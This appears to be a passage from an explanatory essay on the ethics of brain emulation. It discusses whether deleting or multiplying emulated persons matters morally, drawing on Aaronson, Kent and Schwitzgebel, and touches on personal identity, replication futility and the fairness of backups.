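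One respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would be glad to have survived, while an emulation of a sceptic would be upset to discover what it was. If so, nobody could find out whether an emulation is the same person by running the procedure and asking it, because Ines's emulation would give the answer Ines would have given, whether or not it was true.

### What a copy is worth

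If the laboratory can run Ines twice, it has to decide whether deleting one copy is as bad as killing her. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that murder is terrible partly because, like the burning of the Library of Alexandria, it destroys something irreplaceable. On this view, deleting the last copy of an emulation is as bad as murder, but deleting one of several is at worst like damaging property, because someone can restore it. Aaronson also conjectures that nobody can perfectly copy a living brain, in which case killing a human being always destroys something irreplaceable.

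Irreplaceable loss is surely part of what makes death bad, but it can't be all of it. Suppose a technician deletes A on Monday and B on Tuesday, before the two differ much. On Aaronson's suggestion, the first deletion is like breaking a vase and the second is like murder, although A and B had the same future to lose. If B had instead been living her own life in another city, deleting A would erase A's last months whatever happened to B.

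Kent asks the opposite question, whether it is good to create more copies. Suppose N young people are dying of a disease that has spared their brains, and a laboratory can either emulate each of them once or emulate one of them, Alice, N times. The emulations are isolated from the outside world and from one another. Every copy of Alice lives exactly the same happy life, and none knows about the others. Kent assumes that the emulations are conscious and preserve identity. Copying Alice would probably be cheaper, because the laboratory would have to scan only one brain.

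If each life has value V and values simply add up, both plans are worth NV and the laboratory should choose the cheaper one. Kent describes two intuitions against this. According to replication futility, running Alice's life again adds nothing. According to replication inferiority, N copies of Alice are worth less than N different people. A simple formula covers the range. If each repetition is worth a fraction r of the one before, the total is

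V(1 + r + r² + … + rᴺ⁻¹)

When r is 1, the total is NV. However many copies there are, the total is V when r is 0 and less than 2V when r is ½.

Kent finds it hard to escape the feeling that a billion identical Alices would be less good than a billion different people, but he admits that the usual explanation, diminishing returns, fails. An eleventh orange is worth less to someone who has just eaten ten, whereas each Alice is, as far as she knows, living for the first time. Fairness gives a better reason, because it seems unjust to give one patient N lives and leave the others to die. That supports spreading the benefit, but it doesn't show that each extra life is worth less to whoever lives it.

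The best argument for futility concerns how to count copies. If an engineer split every wire in Alice's computer lengthwise, it would arguably become two computers running the same program. It is hard to believe that this would double the happiness in the world. If it doesn't, perhaps two identical computers in different buildings also produce only one set of experiences. Someone who thinks experience depends on the physical hardware can reject this step.

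Kent's conclusions extend to nearly identical copies. If one Alice briefly sees a slightly different shade of red from the other, that can hardly restore the full value of a separate life. So anyone who accepts futility for perfect copies should accept something close to it for near-perfect ones, and must then say how different two lives have to be for both to count fully. Kent warns that people could misuse such a measure to devalue groups whose members supposedly live alike, and suggests treating all actual human lives as different enough to count fully.

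The view that identical experiences count only once is much harder to accept for bad lives. If it were true, a laboratory that was already torturing one emulation of Ines could start a million identical copies and do no further wrong. Few people would believe this, and a cautious laboratory shouldn't rely on it. But such a laboratory could still doubt that a million happy copies of Ines would be a million times as good as one.

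Backups raise a related question of fairness. Schwitzgebel asks whom firefighters should save if they can reach either two ordinary humans or two artificial neighbours who have seven-month-old backups. He thinks they should probably save the humans, who would lose everything. But if rescuers and hospitals always put irreplaceable people first, being impossible to copy becomes a privilege, and artificial persons don't have fully equal rights. An emulation of Ines might then have a reason to refuse a backup, because making one would lower her priority for rescue and medical care.
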